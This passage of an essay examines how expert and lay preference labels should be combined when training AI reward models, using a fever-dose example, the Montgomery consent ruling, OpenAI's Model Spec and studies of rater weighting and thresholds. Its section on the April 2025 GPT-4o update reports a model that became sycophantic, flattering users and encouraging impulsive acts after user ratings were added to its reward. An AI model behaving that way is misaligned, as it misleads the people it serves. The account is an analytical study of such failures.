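For the fever question, paediatricians would label the dose and parents would label the clarity. This proposal is the most convincing, because the arguments for experts, users and the public are each strong on some questions and weak on others. But after the paediatricians have marked A as correct and the parents have marked B as clearer, somebody still has to decide how much correctness is worth giving up for clarity. Coyne acknowledges this and replies that the developer must choose a role to answer that question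 too.

### How the courts divided a similar question

Courts in Britain have spent decades deciding which parts of a medical decision belong to the doctor. The 1957 English case *Bolam* held that a doctor is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. In 1985 the House of Lords largely applied the same test to what doctors tell patients about risks, so a doctor could leave out a risk if enough respectable colleagues would have done the same.

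The UK Supreme Court abandoned this approach to advice in a Scottish case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (Kerr and Reed, 2015). Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes. When she was pregnant in 1999, there was a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention it. McLellan thought the chance of a grave injury to the baby was very small, and she believed that most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean, which she considered against their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and a lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

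The lower courts found for the health board, because its medical experts considered McLellan's silence acceptable. The Supreme Court found for Montgomery.

Nobody disputed the 9–10% figure. McLellan was thinking mainly of lasting injury to the baby. If the shoulders get stuck, the risk of nerve damage to the arm is about 0.2%, and the risk that a trapped umbilical cord will cause cerebral palsy or death is below 0.1%. But stuck shoulders are also an emergency for the mother, who may need traumatic procedures and may bleed heavily. McLellan and Montgomery might well have weighed these outcomes differently, but Montgomery couldn't weigh a risk she hadn't heard of. The doctor had created a knowledge gap so that a difference in how they weighed the outcomes wouldn't affect the decision.

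Kerr and Reed reasoned that medical skill can establish which risks a treatment carries, but not whether patients should hear about them, because patients are entitled to decide which risks to run, and their reasons needn't be medical. They added that the *Bolam* test could lead courts to approve differences between doctors that came only from how much respect each had for patients. Similarly, a panel of doctors giving preference labels might agree that an answer should omit a risk, but their agreement may reflect a shared attitude rather than their medical training.

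Under the new test, a doctor must take reasonable care to tell the patient about any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant, or if the doctor ought to realise that this particular patient would. The judges point to an Australian case in which a woman already blind in one eye had an operation that put her other eye at risk. That risk mattered more to her than to most patients, so a percentage alone can't show whether a risk is material.

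A doctor may still withhold information about a risk if hearing it would seriously harm the patient's health, and needn't discuss risks before urgently treating someone who is unconscious. Patients may also choose not to hear about the risks. But a doctor can't withhold them just because she thinks the patient would make a bad choice.

The UK Supreme Court later ruled in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) that doctors keep authority over part of the decision. A cardiologist had not discussed anti-inflammatory drugs with a patient who had chest pains, because she didn't consider them appropriate. The court held that the professional standard determines which treatments are reasonable alternatives. But according to Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023), a doctor who has identified several reasonable treatments can't mention only the one she prefers.

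### What carries over to AI answers

A laboratory could divide its labelling work in much the same way. Paediatricians would say which advice for a feverish child is medically acceptable and what risks each option carries. Parents would then choose among the acceptable options.

The idea of a material risk would be particularly useful for writing rubrics. Doctors could list every risk an answer might mention, and parents could mark the ones that would affect their decision. Neither group could do this well alone. Parents who compare two finished answers can't notice a risk that both answers leave out, and a doctor who decides alone may leave out a risk because she expects it to change the patient's mind, as McLellan did.

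Kerr and Reed also warn against giving too much information. A doctor doesn't fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical details the patient can't be expected to grasp. Some survivors in Prakash and colleagues' study had a similar complaint. A rubric should therefore deduct points for warnings that hardly any user would find material.

Other parts of the law apply less well to preference labels. *Montgomery* concerns one patient and her own body, whereas a label affects answers to thousands of strangers. The judgment also relies on a conversation in which the doctor learns what matters to the patient. A rater usually sees a few lines of text and may mark down a reply that only asks for the child's age, even though a good doctor would ask that first.

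The law sets a minimum standard for doctors, and a court can later investigate whether a doctor met it. A preference label records only which of two answers a rater judged better, and both may be good enough or both inadequate. A user who never learns what an answer left out has little reason to complain.

Critics of the new test feared it would encourage defensive practice. Kerr and Reed replied that patients who understand the risks and choose for themselves may be less likely to sue. They cite no data for this prediction, so a developer shouldn't assume that fuller answers will make professional raters less cautious.

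### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback can also mislead a developer when nobody has withheld anything. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

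The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this change and several others combined to weaken its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went with the users and released the model. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. OpenAI now calls the release "the wrong call" and says it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

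The testers seem to have judged the model better than users did, but they were experienced model designers who had absorbed OpenAI's own rules for how its models should behave, not outside professionals such as doctors or psychologists. In Coyne's terms, they were extending the developer's judgment. None of them explicitly identified the problem, sycophancy, in the hands-on tests, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

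One episode can't show how often such testers are right either. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates are bad, and the testers feel uneasy about 9 of those but also about 30 of the 90 good ones. They would object to 39 updates, 30 of which were good. OpenAI hasn't published figures like these. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, says that relying on such impressions "feels risky", even though they were right this time.

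The episode is much better evidence against treating a quick approval as a user's considered preference. A thumbs up shows that someone liked a reply, usually before they knew whether it helped. User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it recognised the problem that weekend. Users' opinions may have become more informative once many people had used the model for a few days.

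OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the user data look good. That gives its own designers a veto but professional raters no extra authority.

### What OpenAI's published rules say

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Rules that nobody can override come first, followed by OpenAI's other instructions, those of companies that build products on its models, and those of users. Defaults come last, and a model can drop them if the context suggests the user wants something else. OpenAI prefers to put as many of its own instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

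The document gives a wrong medication dose as an example of a model's mistake. The model should try to avoid such errors, express uncertainty, and give users the information they need to make their own decisions. This is similar to the principle in *Montgomery*. But a warning that a dose might be wrong is of little use to Maria unless it includes where to find the right one.

Users are free only within limits that OpenAI sets, and one of the company's three stated goals is to protect itself from legal and reputational harm. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have contributed text to the rules, and a group from across the company approves the final changes. OpenAI has revised the rules in response to public comments, but the public doesn't have a vote, so by Coyne's definitions outsiders give evidence while the developer keeps the authority.

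OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason to leave many choices to users, but the company still has to use judgment because it chooses the defaults, and most users probably never change them. OpenAI acknowledges that deciding what counts as "helpful and safe" involves values.

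*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule on professional standards from the February 2025 version, "Provide information without giving regulated advice". It resembles the distinction between legal information and legal opinion that the lawyers in Cheong and colleagues' workshops wanted chatbots to observe. Companies building on the model can switch off this default, but users, who rank below them, cannot. A firm that sells a legal assistant could therefore let it give legal advice, while a tenant facing eviction couldn't switch off the rule by asking for that advice.

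These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match it. The documents also don't specify whether professionals, crowdworkers or users should label each kind of answer.

### Users who want flattery

Suppose a man shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw and gets two replies. One praises the plan, and the other kindly points out the flaw. He gives the praise a thumbs up.

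He may believe the praise, in which case he has a knowledge gap like Maria's. Or he may know the plan is weak and want encouragement before he goes back to it. A researcher could tell the two apart by pointing out the flaw and asking him to choose again. Lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study often overlooked such endorsement, so many people who seem to choose flattery may not recognise it as flattery.

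A developer can also ask users in advance whether they want to hear about flaws in their work. Some apparently do, since OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions requests for critical feedback. If a user says he wants criticism but later gives a thumbs up to a response that flatters him, his stated wish seems the better guide, because he wasn't reacting to a compliment when he expressed it.

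Some people will still prefer praise when they know what they are getting. OpenAI's rules let users steer a model's tone, but only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. This is a sensible compromise, because someone who writes "just encourage me tonight" has shown that he knows the reply will be one-sided, and a thumbs up doesn't show that. The rules also forbid white lies that are against the user's best interest, but somebody has to judge what that interest is, and the rule can become paternalistic too if the developer always decides.

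### When someone else bears the risk

In the fever example, the parent asks the question but the child takes the medicine. Paul may accept a confusing or even risky answer about his own headache, but he has less right to accept one for a child who can't agree to it. Paediatricians' labels on safety therefore deserve more weight here than they would if Paul were the patient.

With adults, the people at risk may be strangers. A lorry driver might ask how to stay awake for another six hours. He knows his deadline and may accept the danger to himself, but other drivers haven't agreed to the danger he poses to them. A sleep researcher can estimate how likely he is to crash, but she isn't trained to judge how much danger other people should have to accept, and his deadline doesn't give him the authority to decide that. A representative body has a better claim to decide it than either of them. For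 now, developers mostly decide. OpenAI does so through rules that users can't override, including rules against causing direct physical harm to people.

### When the user is a professional

Professionals use these models too. A paediatrician who asks about a dose wants the number and perhaps a source, not advice to see a doctor. Other paediatricians can judge both the accuracy and the style of the answer, so expert raters and users largely prefer the same answers. The child is still a third party affected by the answer, which makes an accurate dose more important but doesn't make a long explanation more useful.

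A paediatrician is a lay user when she asks about her lease. Whether a user counts as a professional therefore depends on the question, as does whether a rater counts as an expert. Whose preferences to follow also depends on what the user will do with the answer. If the paediatrician asks for a leaflet to give to parents, other paediatricians should check the dose, but parents are better judges of whether the leaflet is clear.

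A model often can't tell who is asking. Anyone can claim to be a nurse, and many nurses won't mention it. If a laboratory collects labels from paediatricians who imagine a colleague reading the answer, the reward model may learn to score terse answers with a number in them higher, and readers who aren't clinicians will get those answers too. The laboratory should at least tell raters which reader to imagine and record that reader with each label.

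## How can expert and user labels be combined in one reward model?

A developer usually trains one chatbot and needs one score for each answer, even if paediatricians should decide questions about doses and parents should decide questions about clarity. The simplest way to get that score is to pool everyone's labels and fit the Bradley-Terry formula to them. The result depends on how many labels each group happened to supply, so pooling is less neutral than it looks.

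In the fever example, paediatricians pick answer A, which is terse but has the right dose, with probability 0.73, while parents like Maria and Paul pick it with probability 0.38. The table shows what the reward model learns from different mixtures of the two groups' labels.

| Share of labels from parents | Share of all labels for A | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 65% | 50% | 0 |
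| 70% | 48% | −0.1 |
| 83% | 44% | −0.3 |

The correct answer scores slightly higher when experts and parents supply equal numbers of labels, but the answer with the wrong dose scores higher when parents supply 70% of them. The last row shows the mix a laboratory would get if an expert label cost five times as much as a lay one and it spent the same amount on each group.

These leads are small, but reinforcement learning trains the model towards whichever answer scores higher, so a modest change in hiring could change the answer that most users see. Whoever set the budget would, probably without knowing it, have decided how much correctness to give up for clarity.

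### What pooled labels measure

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when its input omits something that affects the labels. They call the missing information hidden context. It could be who the rater is, what they know or which instructions they followed.

A reward model fitted to expert and user labels together provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule that some voting systems also use. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, and a model that can give each answer any score, so a real reward model will follow the rule only roughly.

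The Borda count doesn't account for how much each rater gains or loses. In an example from the paper, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80 students, a loss of 1 unit each, and is worth 50 units to each of the other 20. The total benefit is 1,000 units and the total harm is 80, but the labels are 80 to 20 against including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

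Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can recover the average benefit in every case from comparisons alone, however many it has. For example, a paediatrician who thinks B's dose could kill a child may give the same label as one who thinks it merely wasteful.

The Borda count can also depend on which other answers the raters see. Suppose 60 paediatricians and 40 parents compare A, B and a third answer, C, which is a slightly less clear copy of B. The paediatricians rank them A, B, C and the parents B, C, A. A beats B by 60 to 40, but B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A only 60%, because everyone prefers B to C. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters think A is better.

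The paediatricians could prevent this by lying. If they all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooling gives raters an incentive to misreport in this way. Crowdworkers with no stake in the outcome seem unlikely to do so, but the risk seems greater with doctors, who care what chatbots tell their patients.

### Weighting raters by their reliability

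One alternative is to give more weight to raters who make fewer mistakes. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It needs several labels per item but no answer key, and it works in a loop:

1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, treating those guesses as correct.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to the raters who now look reliable.
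4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates settle.

If raters make independent errors on a question with two options, a rater who is right with probability a should get a weight of ln(a / (1 − a)). This weight is 2.2 for a rater who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one who is right 60% of the time, so it takes six of the weaker raters to outvote the stronger one.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while training the language model itself, which also works when each item has only one label. They assume that the probability of rater i giving label y is

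P(y) = βᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here P_model(y) is the model's probability for that label, K is the number of possible labels, and βᵢ is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. A rater with a β of 1 chooses labels with the model's probabilities, and one with a β of 0 guesses at random. Training adjusts the model and every β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If a rater picks a label that the model gives a 20% chance, that label affects the model about eleven times as much when the rater's β is 1 as when it is 0.2.

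On three collections of real labels from crowdworkers who varied widely in quality, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. For example, a model trained with this method to spot personal attacks in Wikipedia discussions was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% when every label counted equally. On a fourth collection, from trained raters of similar quality, the method made almost no difference. The researchers had built each training pool from the workers who agreed most and least with the correct labels, so the gains would probably be smaller with an ordinary mix of raters.

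This method may be unreliable for preference labels, which usually have two options, because Ghiasvand and colleagues found that it estimates expertise poorly in that case. On one set of two-option questions, it gave a simulated rater who was right 90% of the time a β of 0.28, when about 0.8 would have matched that accuracy. Their tests also used classification and multiple-choice questions rather than preference labels, and models of at most 780 million parameters.

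Second, there must be some way to determine which raters are reliable. In one simulation, one rater was right 90% of the time and two others only 10%. On science questions with four options, Dawid and Skene's method then did worse than counting every label equally (19.4% vs. 44.9%), because it treated the two inaccurate raters as reliable. The newer method reached 56.6%.

But on questions with two options, a rater who is right 10% of the time picks the wrong answer 90% of the time, so from the labels alone, the two bad raters look like the reliable ones. The largest model still answered 76% of these questions correctly, presumably because it had learned enough in earlier training to favor the good rater's labels. If so, a model's earlier training helps determine which raters it favors. That would be a problem if the model had learned the old advice about peanuts and one up-to-date allergist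 disagreed with it.

Both methods treat every disagreement as error. Ghiasvand and colleagues say they want to recover a correct label, not to represent different people's views. This is the right aim for a drug dose, but it fails with someone like Paul. If eight paediatricians and two parents like him label many pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is clear, he will keep choosing against the majority, and the method will estimate that he often makes mistakes.

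If seven parents disagree with three paediatricians, weighting raters by agreement would make the doctors look less accurate. Dawid and Skene's method could even count the doctors' votes in reverse, because it gives a negative weight to anyone who seems to be wrong more than half the time. So the result still depends on the mix of raters, and weighting by agreement can increase the larger group's advantage.

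A developer can avoid much of this by asking raters which answer is correct on pairs with a ground truth and using the resulting weights only for labels about correctness.

### Choosing which rater to ask

A developer can also use information about expertise before collecting labels. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, add one term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(βᵢ(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B)))

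In this formula, β measures how consistently the rater picks the better option, and a β of 0 means the rater is guessing. It depends on the question as well as the rater, so a cardiologist might have a high β for chest pain and a low one for rashes.

The two researchers tested the idea on simulated robots learning to balance a pole or to walk, with feedback from four artificial teachers who each had a specialty. Always asking the teacher with the highest β, instead of a random one, raised the walking robot's average score from 259 to 890. The balancing robot's average rose from 396 to 756, but this gain is less certain because its scores varied widely over only five runs.

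However, the system knew each teacher's β in advance, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with people. They also point out that some comparisons fall outside every teacher's specialty. Suppose someone asks whether an employer can fire her for taking a certain medicine, and one answer is better on the law and the other on the drug. Neither a lawyer nor a doctor can easily judge which answer is better overall.

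Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, added costs and a way to estimate β. For the estimate, every teacher judges the same pair, in which one option is known to be better. If a teacher picks the better option with probability P, then β is proportional to ln(P / (1 − P)), the expression used for the voting weights above.

The system keeps a running estimate of how good each option is. At every step, it either acts on that estimate or asks a teacher for a comparison, choosing between them by simulating the results of each. In simulated tasks such as recommending conference papers, it learned more accurate values when it could choose its teacher than when it was given one at random.

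By a rough calculation, a laboratory trying to find out which of two answers is better would need about six labels from raters who are right 60% of the time to match one from a paediatrician who is right 73% of the time. If her label costs five times as much as one of theirs, it is slightly better value. But if the raters are right only 38% of the time, as Maria is, buying more of their labels makes the laboratory more confident in the wrong answer.

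A less reliable rater can sometimes be more informative. A perfectly consistent expert picks A every time, whether A is slightly or vastly better than B. A noisier rater picks A more often when the difference is larger, so how often she makes mistakes shows how large the difference is.

Freedman and colleagues assume that all teachers want the same thing and differ only in how reliably they choose it. On that assumption, Paul seems no more reliable than a coin toss, so the system has no reason to ask him. Freedman and colleagues also warn that biased estimates could lead a system to consult some groups too rarely. This failure is harder to notice than a low weight, because nobody can recount labels that were never collected.

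### A separate score for each group

Instead of deciding which raters are reliable, a developer can record which group each rater belongs to and learn one set of scores per group:

P(a rater in group g prefers A to B) = σ(r_g(A) − r_g(B))

In the fever example, A leads by 1 in the paediatricians' scores and trails by 0.5 in the parents'. The developer combines the scores using weights it chooses openly. If the paediatricians' weight is w and the parents' is 1 − w, A's combined lead is w × 1 − (1 − w) × 0.5, which is positive whenever w is more than a third. Hiring more parents makes their scores more precise but doesn't increase their weight.

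Researchers have tried similar ideas on other kinds of labels. According to Ghiasvand and colleagues, Davani and colleagues (2022) found that models which predicted each rater's label separately did better than models trained on majority votes. Gordon and colleagues (2022) proposed "jury learning", in which a developer picks a panel of raters and the system predicts that panel's verdict. A laboratory could use this to predict how, for example, a panel of six parents and six paediatricians would judge a chatbot's answer.

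This approach treats differences between groups as differences in values, so it also preserves mistakes. Maria doesn't want the wrong dose, but her vote for B becomes part of what "parents" prefer. The approach also averages her vote with Paul's as if they had the same reasons.

The scores of different groups may not be on the same scale either. Doubling the noise in a group's choices halves its scores, as in the three-rater example. If the noise in parents' choices doubled, A would trail by only 0.25 in their scores and would win overall if the paediatricians' scores had any weight above a fifth. Parents who were tired or hurried would lose influence even though they cared just as much.

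Often nobody has recorded the relevant groups. For this case, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, the model learns an average μ and a spread s for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution, and like σ it turns any number into a probability. A wide spread in a reply's scores suggests that raters judged it by different standards. The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness labels alone and 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The lower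 figure was a sign of the two standards, even though the model wasn't told about them.

A developer can use a wide spread to decide which answers to look at, but can't tell from it whether the raters disagree because some of them missed an error.

### Correctness first, then preference

The last alternative gives each group a different question. Experts judge whether an answer is correct, users judge which answer they like, and the developer chooses the answer with the highest user score among those that pass:

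choose the answer with the highest u, provided that c ≥ τ

Here c is the estimated probability that experts would find no serious error, u is the users' score, and τ is the threshold. Suppose the chatbot also produces answer D, which has the right dose and fairly clear steps.

| Answer | c (no serious error) | u (users' score) | Passes at τ = 0.90? | Passes at τ = 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct but terse | 0.97 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
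| B: clear but wrong | 0.10 | 0.5 | No | No |
| D: correct and fairly clear | 0.93 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

At a threshold of 0.90, A and D both pass, and users prefer D, so D wins. At 0.95, only A passes. B fails at both thresholds, however many parents like it. The method therefore treats disagreement about correctness as error and all other disagreement as a difference in values, which fits the fever question better than treating all disagreement the same way.

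The closest evidence comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who used the same collection of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They trained ordinary reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together. They then measured how often each model agreed with raters about which reply was more helpful, and how often it preferred a harmful reply when the prompt was a jailbreak, meaning one designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

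| Labels used for training | Agreed on the more helpful reply | Preferred the harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both, pooled | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The pooled model was worse than each specialised model at that model's own task, which is a good reason to keep separate scores when raters have answered separate questions. But the researchers didn't test a threshold, and a strict one might also reject many harmless replies. They did reduce the pooled model's preference for harmful replies to 13.4% by using a version that predicts a range of scores for each reply, then ranking replies by the bottom of that range.

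A threshold also gives experts' errors more influence. If a paediatrician who fears blame counts "watch the child at home" as a serious error, every such answer fails, and parents never get to choose it. In a pooled or weighted score, enough parents could have outvoted her. Outdated beliefs have the same effect. In 2005, almost any panel of paediatricians would have failed an answer that recommended feeding peanuts to infants.

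Narrower questions would help, because "Is this dose within the range on the label?" leaves raters less room for caution than "Is this answer acceptable?" The developer still has to choose the threshold τ, which means deciding how much risk users should run, and different questions may need different thresholds. The developer also has to decide what happens if no answer passes. A reply that admits uncertainty and says where to find the dose seems better than the least bad answer.

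### Should experts score answers or compare them?

To set a threshold, experts have to judge each answer on its own, for example with a rubric. Comparisons alone aren't enough, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, compared rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, using 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic tasks compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers whose analysis, precision, completeness, reasoning, judgment and nuance were "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with an expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. The researchers then checked how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

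| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level answer came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations make the contrast look larger than it is for a single label, because each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers each have a 67% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If a laboratory buys only one of these labels per pair, each label will have a 67% chance of being right.

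More importantly, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the weaker answer in 300 pairs with a version longer than the better answer, and had 12 of the lawyers judge the pairs again. The better answer's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, the better answer would win 57% of comparisons between equally long answers, halfway between those two figures. By this estimate, about two-thirds of its original advantage over chance was associated with length.

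That doesn't prove the lawyers were biased, since a longer legal answer may cover more of what matters, and the new versions may have been better. But 57% isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%. Nobody scored the longer versions with rubrics, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but they leave it unclear how much of the advantage of pairwise choices would remain if the answer could no longer be guessed from length.

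The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. On about three-quarters of the criteria, two answers from different levels got the same number of points. The rubrics may have covered basic content that all three levels included, while the levels differed in depth and nuance. The researchers didn't plant legal errors in the weaker answers, so the study didn't test how well a rubric catches the kind of mistake a threshold is meant to stop. They didn't train any reward models, and no clients took part.

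For the fever question, the paediatricians could probably decide whether an answer passes by checking it against a short list of serious errors. If they also compare answers for completeness, the laboratory should first match the answers for length.

### Telling parents about the dose first

Whichever method a developer chooses, it can first remove some of the conflict by giving users relevant facts. In the earlier example, telling an even mix of parents like Maria and Paul about B's dose raised the share preferring A from 38% to 55%. Any mixture of parents and paediatricians then favours A, the correct answer, and the hiring budget affects only the size of its lead. But if three-quarters of parents were like Paul, only 47% would prefer A even after being told about the dose, and B would win again once parents supplied more than 87% of the labels.

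Separate scores also make it easier to find an answer that satisfies both groups. A pooled score shows only that A and B are nearly tied, while separate scores show that A needs clearer steps and B needs the right dose. Reinforcement learning can then reward the model for writing an answer like D, which has both. Paul preferred B for its clear steps, not its wrong dose, and he wasn't offered an answer with clear steps and the right dose.

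To compare the methods directly, researchers would have paediatricians and parents label the same pairs, with separate labels for correctness and clarity, and record which group each rater belonged to. They would then train a reward model with each method and test it on new pairs, checking its choices against known doses and against what parents choose once they know the facts. They should also vary the share of labels from parents to see which methods give the same results when only the mix of raters changes.
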